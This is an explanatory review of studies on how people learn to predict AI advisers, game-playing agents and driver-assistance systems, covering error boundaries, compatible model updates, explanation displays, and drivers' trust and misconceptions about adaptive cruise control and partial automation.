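A person's mental model of an AI's error boundary is their view of which inputs they can trust the AI on. They may have to build it from different information than the AI has. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take their medication, which isn't in the AI's records, while the AI may have lab trends that the doctor hasn't looked at. The AI's mistakes can then seem erratic to the doctor even if they follow a simple rule in the AI's data.

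In the experiment, workers inspected objects on a simulated assembly line and decided whether each was defective. An adviser called Marvin made a recommendation. Workers who accepted it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the correct answer but earned them nothing. The researchers generated the correct answers at random, so workers could learn when Marvin was wrong but not how to spot defective objects themselves.

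These payoffs avoid the problem that complicated the baseball results. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, always accepting earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, and so does always computing, so people can reliably profit only by knowing where the errors are.

One worker learned Marvin's error pattern in stages. Marvin was wrong about all small circles and nothing else, and the worker could see each object's size, shape and color. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker started overriding Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones, and lost money on several of those. The worker then learned to override the blue ones, made one more mistake on a red one, and finally concluded that color didn't matter. Most of the worker's mistakes came before about round 45. For much of that time, the worker's rule was correct but too narrow, and only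 losing money on another error could reveal this.

Workers earned less when the boundary was more complicated. For example, they did better when Marvin failed only on red squares than when it also failed on small circles. Similarly, people in the feed experiment could predict an algorithm only if they could think of what it did as one idea. Workers also earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider. But when the number of features was held fixed, they earned more if the boundary mentioned more of them, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific.

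The randomness of Marvin's errors also affected how well workers did. In some versions, Marvin erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects inside the boundary and never outside it. Workers found this harder but still improved over time. In another version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside it, and the share of workers making the right choice stayed near 50%.

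This doesn't show that people can't learn a boundary with errors on both sides. With this version's error rates, a worker who knows the boundary perfectly and accepts Marvin's advice outside it earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent per object there, instead of 4 cents when the errors stay inside. The worker also loses 16 cents on about every seventh of those objects. Some workers may have found the pattern and reasonably decided that it wasn't worth much. The practical result is similar for a real-world supervisor, because occasional errors where the AI is usually right hurt people who were right to trust it.

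The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That must also have removed some who tried and failed, so the results probably overstate how quickly people learn.

### When an update moves the errors

What a worker learns about Marvin stays useful only if Marvin keeps making errors on the same kinds of cases. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) and a shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, study what happens when an update changes those errors. They give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to the hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that it can be trusted on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients,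 and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

An update is compatible with a particular user if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. Developers usually can't know what each user believes, so the researchers also define a stricter condition that protects everyone, under which the new version must be right wherever the old one was. Few updates will meet it completely. The compatibility score measures how close an update comes:

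compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose Marvin judges 100 objects and is wrong about 20 of them, all blue squares. A worker who has learned this accepts Marvin's advice on the other 80 and earns 4 cents for each, or $3.20 in total. Either of two updates would raise Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

| | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
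|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 blue squares | 15 small blue squares | 15 small red circles |
| Compatibility score | – | 80/80 = 1 | 65/80 = 0.81 |
| Earnings if the worker changes nothing | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Earnings once the worker has relearned | – | $3.40 | $3.40 |

With the incompatible update, the worker accepts 65 correct recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. The worker loses almost all the profit even though the AI has improved. The last row shows that this loss is temporary if the worker finds the new boundary.

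The researchers tested this kind of update on real workers. The game lasted 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Workers who got a compatible update earned more than they would have without one. Those whose update introduced new errors earned less than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn the boundary. Their performance fell after the update and later stabilized. The size of the loss depends on the game's payoffs, in which one wrong acceptance cancels the earnings from four correct ones. With milder penalties, the extra accuracy might have made up for the confusion.

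Ordinary training does little to prevent such updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets made the models more accurate, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the low end, the new model got 60% of the cases the old model had gotten right wrong. Updates to a mature product may well be less disruptive, because going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic change.

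Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train for. A model normally learns by minimizing a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. The researchers add a penalty for new errors:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

A larger λ (lambda) penalizes the new model more for mistakes that the old one didn't make. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to each user, in the hope of a better trade-off.

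Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that in informal tests, people who had learned to predict one question-answering model could also predict another. This is compatible with the Marvin results if the two models shared tendencies, such as answering "no" to questions about rain. Chandrasekaran and colleagues still recommend a period of practice after every major update.

Marvin's users could relearn because they saw the consequence of each mistake immediately. The doctor would have to wait up to 30 days to see whether a patient came back, and would need many more patients to tell a new pattern of errors among the elderly from bad luck.

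## Game-playing agents

Marvin's users had to learn where an adviser went wrong. With a game-playing agent, people have to predict its choices, which depend on how it weighs competing goals in a situation that its earlier moves helped create.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI. Most of them (78%) had spent at least ten hours playing real-time strategy games, in which players command forces on a map. The researchers built a much simpler game of this kind. On each map, the agent had to attack one of four objects, which could be enemies or friends. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points when it or its friends were damaged. After destroying something, it moved to a new map with its remaining health. The agent had trained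 on 30,000 practice games using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error.

At each of 14 decision points, participants saw the map, said which object the agent would attack and why, and then saw what it did. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

The researchers divided participants into four groups, which saw different information after each prediction. One group saw only the agent's move and its effect on the score. Another also saw saliency maps, which highlight the features of the game map that most affected the agent's estimates. The researchers made these by changing one feature at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the estimates changed. A third group saw reward bars instead of saliency maps, and the fourth saw both.

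The reward bars come close to showing how the agent decides. For every possible attack, it estimates six kinds of future gain or loss, such as the points from destroying an enemy fort or the penalty for damaging a friendly one. It then picks the attack with the highest total:

expected score of an attack = sum of its six expected gains and losses

Each bar showed one of the six amounts.

### A rule that worked and then failed

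Accuracy depended heavily on the situation. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the group without displays predicted correctly. At two others, the tenth and the twelfth, no group did better than guessing.

The reasons participants gave suggest that some expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health, and that this rule was only sometimes right. One participant used it to predict the sixth decision correctly. Another used it at the fourth decision to pick an enemy tank, but the agent attacked a different enemy, and 77% of participants predicted this decision wrongly. The rule also failed someone at the tenth decision, when the agent faced several similar enemies and chose neither the strongest nor the weakest. People with no idea how an agent works should score about 25% on average, so a score well below that suggests that many participants share a wrong idea.

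No group improved over the session, but people may still have been learning. Everyone faced the decisions in the same order, and two of the hardest came tenth and twelfth, which could have hidden any improvement. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that 14 decisions may have been too few. Vicki's predictors improved a lot, but they had 50 rounds of feedback on a single question.

The displays helped with some decisions and hurt with others. About two-thirds of the people who predicted the fourth decision correctly had seen reward bars, compared with about half of all participants. But at the sixth, ninth and eleventh decisions, people who saw both displays did worst and people who saw neither did best. Some people in the group with both displays tried to take everything into account when "attack the weakest enemy" would have been enough. That group also ran out of time 17 times, compared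 with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that using both displays took disproportionate mental effort.

After the last decision, participants described how the agent made its choices. The researchers gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as the agent trying to maximize its score, with small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for mistakes. The group with both displays scored clearly higher than the group with neither.

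### A learned fear of harming friends

A few of the descriptions also identified a flaw in the agent. Its estimates often included a large penalty for harming friends even when it was considering an attack on an enemy, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no alternative. Anderson and colleagues call this flaw paranoia and traced it to the way the agent had learned.

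An agent has to try moves of unknown value while learning, so this one made some of its moves at random. The share of random moves fell from 90% at the start of training to 10%. Its learning method, SARSA, estimates the value of each move from what the agent does next, including its random moves. Suppose one of the four objects on the next map is a friendly city, and attacking it loses the agent 100 points. If the agent moves at random 10% of the time, it will attack the city by accident on 2.5% of such turns, for an expected loss of 2.5 points. With 90% random moves, the expected loss is 22.5 points. The random moves stopped when training ended, but the estimates still included the expected losses from them.

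Only eight of the 124 participants pointed out that the agent overestimates the danger to its friends, and all eight had seen reward bars. One wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen" if it met a map full of friendly forts. People who saw only the moves had little chance of noticing, because an agent that overestimates this danger will often attack the same targets as one that estimates it correctly.

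The participant with the highest-scoring description thought the fear also explained why the agent chose targets that would do it a lot of damage. On this account, the agent expected to do less harm to its friends if it died sooner. If that is right, the flaw did affect the agent's moves, but someone could have predicted those moves correctly without knowing why the agent made them.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

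Some of the same researchers later found a similar split with a different agent. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, had 69 people without AI training watch an agent play a version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares and four in a row to win. The agent scored each square as its estimated chance of winning if it moved there minus its estimated chance of losing, and based its moves on these scores. Participants predicted 17 of its moves over three games.

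Everyone saw charts of the agent's scores after each move. Of the 69 people, 35 saw a version that a design team had reworked to suit a wider range of problem-solving styles. This version gave the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing, and listed the agent's five best options for the move it had just made.

People earned or lost points for their comments about the agent, under a scheme that relied on the judgment of the agent's creator. For example, they earned 15 points for saying that the agent ignored its opponent's moves and lost 15 for saying that it was learning. The group with the reworked version averaged 129 points, compared with 109 for the group with the original, but made slightly worse predictions. Average errors didn't differ significantly among the 17 predictions, so there is no sign that people improved with practice.

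The evidence for both differences between the groups is weak. The difference in points was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction. On a two-sided test, there is about a 10% chance of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally good, and the figure for predictions is 9%. The scoring also counted every mention of an idea, which favored people who wrote more. It is safer to conclude that the redesign didn't noticeably help people predict than that it harmed them.

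The ninth move of the first game shows how an explanation can mislead. With the original version, 20 of 34 people predicted the move correctly, compared with 8 of 35 with the reworked one. Hamid and colleagues attribute the difference to the reworked version's list of five best options. The list described the agent's previous move, and the opponent's reply had changed the game so much that the correct square was no longer on it. But only ten people with the reworked version chose a square from the list, compared with five who chose the same squares without having seen it, so the list explains less than half of the gap.

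Another possible reason is that people had to see that the agent would block its opponent to predict this move. People with the reworked version were more likely to say that the agent ignored its opponent's moves. This answer earned them points for understanding, but it would have given them a reason not to expect a block.

### Why describing and predicting come apart

A person can know how an agent decides without knowing the amounts involved. Suppose that in the four-target game, the agent expects 110 points from attacking a fort, minus a penalty of 35 for harm to friends, for a total of 75. It expects 70 points from attacking a tank, minus a penalty of 10, for a total of 60, so it attacks the fort. Someone who says "it adds up the gains and losses and takes the highest total" has described its rule correctly. But if they think the fort's penalty is 60, they will calculate a total of 50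 and predict the tank.

Some participants may also have described the agent correctly by repeating what they had read on the screen. Of the 46 who told Anderson and colleagues that the agent maximized its score, 36 had seen reward bars, which are almost entirely about score.

Hamid and colleagues suggest that the explanations taught facts about the agent, while predicting its moves is a skill that takes practice. Participants in both experiments got some practice, since they saw the agent's real move after each prediction. If the suggestion is right, 14 or 17 varied situations are too few to learn that skill.

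People can also predict well but describe badly, as many participants in the feed experiment did. A score on one task is therefore poor evidence of ability on the other, and which task matters depends on what a person needs to do. Hamid and colleagues give the example of a person buying a self-driving car, who may need to predict whether the car will brake for a pedestrian but not which route it will take. But an accurate description would be more useful than a high prediction score for finding a flaw like the agent's exaggerated fear.

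### When a wrong prediction is nearly right

Scoring predictions as correct only when they match the agent's exact move can understate how well people understand the agent, especially when it rates two moves almost equally. The problem grows with the number of options, and on a board with 36 squares nearly everyone may miss the exact move.

Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, proposed several measures that give credit for near misses. Hamid and colleagues used the one called Loss in Value, which compares two of the agent's own scores:

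prediction error = | score of the agent's move − score of the predicted move |

If the agent scores three squares 0.42, 0.41 and −0.15 and takes the first, predicting the second gives an error of 0.01 and predicting the third gives an error of 0.57. In the experiment, the average error was 0.113 with the original version and 0.126 with the reworked one. *Loss in Value*, by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, reports that this measure showed visible differences between the groups on six of the 17 predictions, while right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference on only one.

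Near ties don't explain why the redesign failed to improve predictions, because this measure already allows for them, but they could explain part of the earlier result. At the tenth and twelfth decisions, the agent chose among similar enemies. If it valued them almost equally, a score below 25% may understate how well a group understood the agent. Near ties are less likely at the fourth decision, where the targets were different kinds of object.

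An average Loss in Value of 0.113 is hard to interpret without knowing how random guessing would have scored, because even a random guess has a small error when all the available moves are about equally good. The measure also relies on the agent's values, which may differ from the user's. Suppose a delivery robot rates two routes as equally good and takes the one that crosses a playground. A user who expected the other route would have a prediction error of zero, despite failing to predict something they would have wanted to prevent. A measure of whether users could notice misbehavior should weight each error by how much the difference matters to people.

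### Guessing words with an AI partner

In the experiments described so far, people watched an agent play. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020), people played with one. One player gives one-word hints about a secret word, and the other tries to guess it. The researchers mostly studied an agent called WordBot, which gave the hints.

No one could have predicted what WordBot would do just from knowing how it was built. It had access to a database of common knowledge with plenty of information about Paris, including the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers therefore worked out an accurate description of WordBot partly by analyzing the games it had played. The description covered WordBot's general way of playing (global behavior), how much it knows about different topics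 (knowledge distribution), and what individual hints are like (local behavior).

In one study, 11 people recruited from IBM played with WordBot while thinking aloud, alone or in pairs. Their most common remarks, 18% of the total, were about something unexpected. Some players kept finding justifications for bad hints, while others immediately blamed the AI and were slow to consider that they had misunderstood it. People often changed their minds about WordBot when they saw the secret word. Few tried to take its point of view, but when one player objected that nobody would use "give" as a hint for "marriage", another replied that a bot might.

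The larger study had 89 online workers play either five or ten rounds as guessers and then answer questions about WordBot. The researchers compared the half who won more often with the half who won less. In the table, higher numbers mean stronger agreement, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Component | Statement about WordBot | What it really does | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
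| Global behavior | Adjusts hints to guesses* | Rarely | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| | Remembers past games* | Never | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Knowledge distribution | Knows popular culture | Knows none | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| | Knows geography | 35% of hints are bad | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| | Knows food | 11% of hints are bad | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Local behavior | Gives many synonyms | 29% of the time | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| | Gives many antonyms* | 11% of the time | 3.5 | 4.6 |

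Gero and colleagues conclude that winners had more accurate mental models and that losers overestimated WordBot. Overestimating it could well make people lose. For example, a player might hear "chill", guess "relax" and then hear "hectic". A player who thinks WordBot is responding to the guess may take "hectic" as a correction and look for the opposite of "relax", while one who knows that it rarely responds to guesses will look for one word that fits both hints.

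But losing could also lead people to overestimate WordBot. Players who don't get the word see more hints, so they have more chances to imagine that one of them was a reply. Losers also agreed more with all seven statements, so they may have had a higher opinion of the AI in general. The results don't show which explanation is correct. Nobody had to predict a hint, so the study measures people's beliefs and not their predictive accuracy.

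People who played ten rounds answered no more accurately than people who played five, even though players learned the secret word after each round. Longer use didn't noticeably correct people's beliefs about the AuPair radio either.

How people explain a failure may affect whether they learn from it. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* describes a session of Hey Robot, a party game in which players try to get a smart speaker to say a particular word without saying it themselves. To choose a question, players have to predict what the answer will contain, and they find out at once whether they were right. After some failures, players began to phrase their questions like web searches because they suspected the speaker was reacting to keywords. Those who blamed themselves for a failure seemed to learn more about the speaker than those who blamed the AI, but this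 is only a hypothesis based on a preliminary look at a single session.

### Simple scripts and language-model agents

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, wrote ten agents that each followed a simple fixed rule in a small grid with walls and colored blocks. One walked up until it hit a wall and then down again, another patrolled the border clockwise, and another carried green blocks to the corners. At each step, an agent could take one of six actions: move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with a block. People watched three runs by an agent and the first 20 steps of a fourth, and then predicted its next five actions.

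Jha and colleagues compared people with ROTE, their own program, which predicts an agent's behavior by writing short computer programs that would reproduce it. ROTE was correct about 52% of the time when predicting several steps ahead. The researchers show people's accuracy only in a chart, but report that ROTE did not do significantly worse than people. The sample was small, so people may still have been somewhat more accurate.

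Even so, people do not seem to have come close to perfect accuracy, although the rules were short and the agents followed them exactly. Random guessing among six actions would be right 17% of the time, which gives 52% accuracy a skill score of 0.42, but that baseline is too low. For example, an agent that walks back and forth along a corridor of eight squares takes seven steps each way, so someone who always predicts that it will repeat its last move is right six times out of seven. For agents like this one, 52% accuracy may show little understanding of the rule.

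In a related test, 25 people predicted the moves of human players who were acting out the same ten scripts. Their predictions were more accurate than ROTE's when the player was pursuing a goal, such as taking blocks to a corner, and less accurate for some repetitive patterns, such as walking in an L-shape. This suggests that people predict an agent more easily when they can see what it is trying to achieve. They may have less of this advantage when the agent's goals are unfamiliar.

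Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE on simulated household assistants controlled by a language model. ROTE correctly predicted which of 19 tools an assistant would use next about 54% of the time, but they didn't ask people to make the same predictions. Few studies have tested how well people can predict language-model agents in games, and most evidence about people's predictions of language models comes from questions and answers.

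## Driver assistance and cockpit autopilots

People in the game experiments had at most a few hours to learn about an agent. A car owner may use the same assistance system for years, and airline pilots train on an autopilot before they rely on it. Researchers have followed drivers for weeks or months as they learned to use adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds the speed the driver sets but slows the car to stay a set distance behind the vehicle ahead. ACC can't handle every situation (it may miss a stopped car, or a motorcycle near the edge of the lane), so the driver has to be ready to take over.

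Researchers studying driver assistance usually describe a situation and ask whether the system will handle it, or they create a situation and time the driver's reaction. They rarely record a driver's prediction and compare it with what the car did next.

### Ten drives on the same route

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC) read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust in the system, acceptance of it and skill in using it rose quickly at first and leveled off after the fifth drive, when they had driven 185 km in about three and a half hours.

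All three followed what psychologists call the power law of learning, under which every doubling of practice brings the same proportional change. In a simple form:

level after *n* drives = *a* × *n*^*b*

Here *a* is the level after the first drive, and *b* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *b* were 0.1, trust would be 7% higher after the second drive than after the first. It would rise another 7% by the fourth drive and another 7% by the eighth. The curve never becomes completely flat, so "after the fifth drive" means roughly when further changes became too small to matter.

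Drivers had read about the limits of adaptive cruise control (ACC) in the manual, but they tended to forget the ones they never encountered on the road. Their trust did not fall as they forgot, so a driver could trust ACC as much after the tenth drive as after the fifth while remembering less about where it fails.

Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also describes an earlier simulator experiment in which trust and knowledge diverged in another way. Fifty-one people drove 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks, using the same ACC. One group had read a correct description of it, a second had read an idealized description that left out problems they would encounter, and a third had read about extra problems that never occurred.

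As people used the system, every group's beliefs moved toward those of the correctly informed group. Trust rose steadily in that group and also among people who had read about too many problems, though they started lower. Among people given the idealized description, trust fell from drive to drive and did not recover, even though they came to understand the system better.

In an emergency, understanding the system also seems to matter more than trusting it. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that when adaptive cruise control failed, users' reactions depended on their mental model of it, not on how much they trusted it.

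The simulator experiment included a measure closer to prediction than a questionnaire. Beggiato recorded how often drivers worked on a visual task during the drive, reasoning that people who expect trouble will pay more attention to the road. Correctly informed drivers did less of the task when a situation came up that ACC might not handle. Drivers given the idealized description did less of it only after such a situation had surprised them once. Those who had read about nonexistent problems had already relaxed by the second drive.

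Forgetting those nonexistent problems made people's beliefs more accurate, but drivers on real roads became less accurate when they forgot the limits described in the manual, because those limits were real. A driver who never encounters a limit can't tell from experience whether it is rare or nonexistent.

Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of different situations a driver has seen the system act in, rather than by hours or distance. By this standard, someone whose car has stayed in its lane through a hundred wide motorway curves may still be inexperienced, and ten drives on one route provide less experience than the distance of 370 km suggests.

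### The first six months of ownership

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, recruited 39 drivers who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) within the previous six weeks. The study followed them for about six months as they drove their own cars, and 37 completed it. At six points during that time, the drivers answered 20 true-or-false questions, rated their confidence in those answers, and described how their car would respond in three traffic situations.

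| Week | Correct on what ACC does | Correct on its limits | Confidence (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

Owners knew from the start what ACC does, but they knew much less about its limits. Nearly all of their improvement on the limits came in the first month or two, and that improvement fell just short of statistical significance. Their confidence rose more than their scores and kept rising after the scores leveled off. Users of the AuPair radio had also become more confident without understanding it any better.

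The scores for limits are less impressive when compared with guessing. Of the 15 questions about limits, 12 were true-or-false and three asked for a description. A person who guessed on the true-or-false questions and got every description wrong would score about 40%, if all questions counted equally. With that baseline, the owners' skill score would have risen from 0.29 to 0.43 in six months.

Drivers varied widely around these averages. Carney and colleagues sorted the owners into four groups by their knowledge and confidence at the end of the study.

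| Group | Drivers | Final score | Change in score | Final confidence | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and confident | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | 93.6% | +19.2 |
| Strong but unconfident | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | 75.0% | +2.8 |
| Weak but confident | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | 89.8% | +18.5 |
| Weak and unconfident | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | 71.1% | +8.9 |

The sorting exaggerates the changes, because anyone who happened to do well on the last test was likely to land in a strong group and so appear to have improved. But it doesn't explain the largest group, the 12 owners who were highly confident after six months and still got a third of the answers wrong.

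After the six months, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator whose ACC failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a vehicle driving near the edge of the lane. Owners with higher test scores did not react significantly faster, but a sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Carney and colleagues then compared the owners with two groups from an earlier experiment, one with extensive training on ACC and one with very little.

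The owners, who had learned from half a year of ordinary driving, knew more than the people with little training but less than those with extensive training. They reacted about as fast as the well-trained group when the vehicle ahead drifted toward the shoulder, but more slowly than that group to the motorcycle.

### What owners believe about their cars

Many newer cars combine adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Engineers call this combination Level 2 or partial automation because the driver still has to supervise it. Some versions can also change lanes or overtake.

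*Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 287 users of driver assistance systems in China, about half of whom owned a Tesla. Respondents averaged 60 out of 100 on 49 statements about the systems, and the highest score was 76. Only 27 people (9%) had a relatively strong mental model of adaptive cruise control and lane centering, yet respondents rated their familiarity with driver assistance at 8.2 out of 10 on average. Most respondents were young men, so other users may know more or less.

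Owners are especially likely to misjudge how ACC handles curves and stationary vehicles. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 130 Volvo XC60 owners, published in 2012, in which about 30% didn't know that ACC has difficulty in curves and roundabouts. In a later survey, 47% of owners had misconceptions about ACC, such as believing that it has no trouble on curvy roads or when approaching a stationary vehicle. The surveys asked different questions, so these percentages can't show whether owners' knowledge has improved or worsened.

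The belief about stationary vehicles may be an example of human projection, the assumption that what is easy for people is also easy for the machine. An attentive person easily notices a stopped car in the middle of the road, and a driver whose ACC has smoothly followed hundreds of moving cars has little reason to suspect that it will respond differently to a stopped one.

### One system under two names

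A driver's first ideas about a system may come from its name, an advertisement or a salesperson. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) tested how much these first ideas matter. In 2019, the study introduced 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., to Super Cruise, the partial automation in a 2018 Cadillac CT6. On certain highways, Super Cruise steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but it can hand back control without notice.

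Half the drivers learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasized what it could do and showed a driver smiling with her hands behind her head. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information. Everyone answered questions about the system, drove it for about 31 miles on a highway, and answered many of the same questions again.

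After the training and before driving, all but two of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. But many were wrong about what the system could do. Even after the drive, only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew that it did not respond to vehicles beside the car, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group. Neither group's answers to this question changed significantly during the drive.

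When driving changed people's beliefs about what the system could handle, it made them more confident, even about things the system couldn't do. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve if the driver had set too high a speed rose from 27% before the drive to 62% afterwards. The AutonoDrive group became more confident that the system could handle heavy snow, although they drove in Maryland between August and October and so can't have learned anything about snow from the drive. More likely, they concluded from a smooth trip on a good road that the system was generally capable.

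The two groups' beliefs did become more alike in one area. Before driving, they differed on all eight questions about whether the car would avoid a collision, and afterwards on only three. The AutonoDrive group's answers did not change significantly, so experience does not appear to have corrected the effect of the misleading introduction. The groups came closer together mainly because the more cautious DriveAssist group became more confident on five of the eight questions. That was overconfidence, because Super Cruise is not a collision-avoidance system.

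The introductions also affected how people drove. In the sampled parts of the drive, the AutonoDrive group had their hands away from the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that when Super Cruise unexpectedly handed back control near the end of the highway, AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond.

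This experiment can't show how much the name contributed, because the training materials changed along with it. *What's in a name?*, a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, asked drivers about five real product names. They were most likely to think a risky behavior was safe when the system was called "Autopilot", so a name can shape expectations by itself. Neither study tested whether this effect lasts over months of driving.

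*Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024), a later account of the Super Cruise experiment, reports that most of the differences between the groups persisted after the drive, which lasted only about half an hour. In Beggiato's simulator, people who had received different introductions to the same ACC drove with it three times and met situations it couldn't handle, and their beliefs became more accurate. Drivers seem to correct false beliefs when the system's behavior contradicts them, which seldom happens on an uneventful highway drive.

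### Watching the road and still crashing

A driver who is wrong about what a car can do might still be safe if they watch the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 106 drivers on a test track. The drivers were Volvo employees who didn't develop automated driving, and the car was a Volvo XC90 with special software that let it drive itself very reliably behind another car.

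After 30 minutes of driving at up to 70 km/h, the car ahead swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could first glimpse the obstacle from a curve about 14 seconds before reaching it. The car ahead then blocked their view until it swerved, which left them about three seconds to act.

In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers got only brief instructions to supervise the car, which braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time, and one fell asleep. The other 76 drivers got clearer instructions and a car that reminded them to watch the road but did not brake for the obstacle. Of these, 60 also had training about a week beforehand on what the car couldn't handle, and half of the 60 got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

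The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the obstacle while looking at it. The crash rate was 31% (5 of 16) among drivers who had only read instructions and 27% (16 of 60) among those who had also had training. The extra training therefore made little visible difference, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

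These drivers were paying attention but still crashed because seeing an obstacle is only part of deciding to brake. Unlike someone driving an ordinary car, a driver supervising automation also has to predict whether the car will act, and if they expect it to avoid the obstacle, they have no reason to intervene. One driver who hit the garbage bag had almost started to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag". In that experiment, the five who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with about 3.5 for those who avoided the bag.

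Drivers may also take time to discover that a prediction of this kind is wrong. Suppose a driver expects the car to start braking two seconds before impact, as it did in the first experiment. The driver gets no sign of trouble until that moment, when the car fails to brake. If they then need one second to understand and react, a car traveling at 70 km/h will be about 19 meters from the obstacle. That is too close to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road, though they may still be able to swerve.

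The 16 drivers who had only read instructions had already seen the car drift into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of them did nothing about it. When a driver didn't react, the car eventually returned to its lane by itself. These drivers may have learned to expect the car to correct its own errors, but that expectation was wrong for what came next.

Some of the crashes may have happened because this was a test. A few drivers said hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Nobody drove the same route without automation, so the 28% doesn't show how many crashes the automation caused.

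A 2026 driving-simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared partial automation with manual driving. In three situations where a hazard developed, drivers using partial automation began braking or steering later than manual drivers and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers responded to the hazards proactively. The delay suggests that supervising a car remains harder than driving one, whatever the cause. It fits Victor and colleagues' explanation, but drivers may also have needed time to get their hands back on the wheel.

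### Losing track of the mode

Even a person who knows exactly what a system can do may mispredict it if they are wrong about what it is doing now. A car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane centering can be controlling its speed and steering, only its speed, or neither. In a sharp bend, the lane centering may switch off while the ACC stays on, so the driver has to steer.

Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, describe mode awareness as knowing which modes a system has and which one it is in. Mode confusion is the failure to keep track of this. For example, some drivers have believed their car was driving itself when it wasn't. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, point out that the growing variety of systems demands more of drivers, because they have to understand each system's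 functions and limits as well as their own role.

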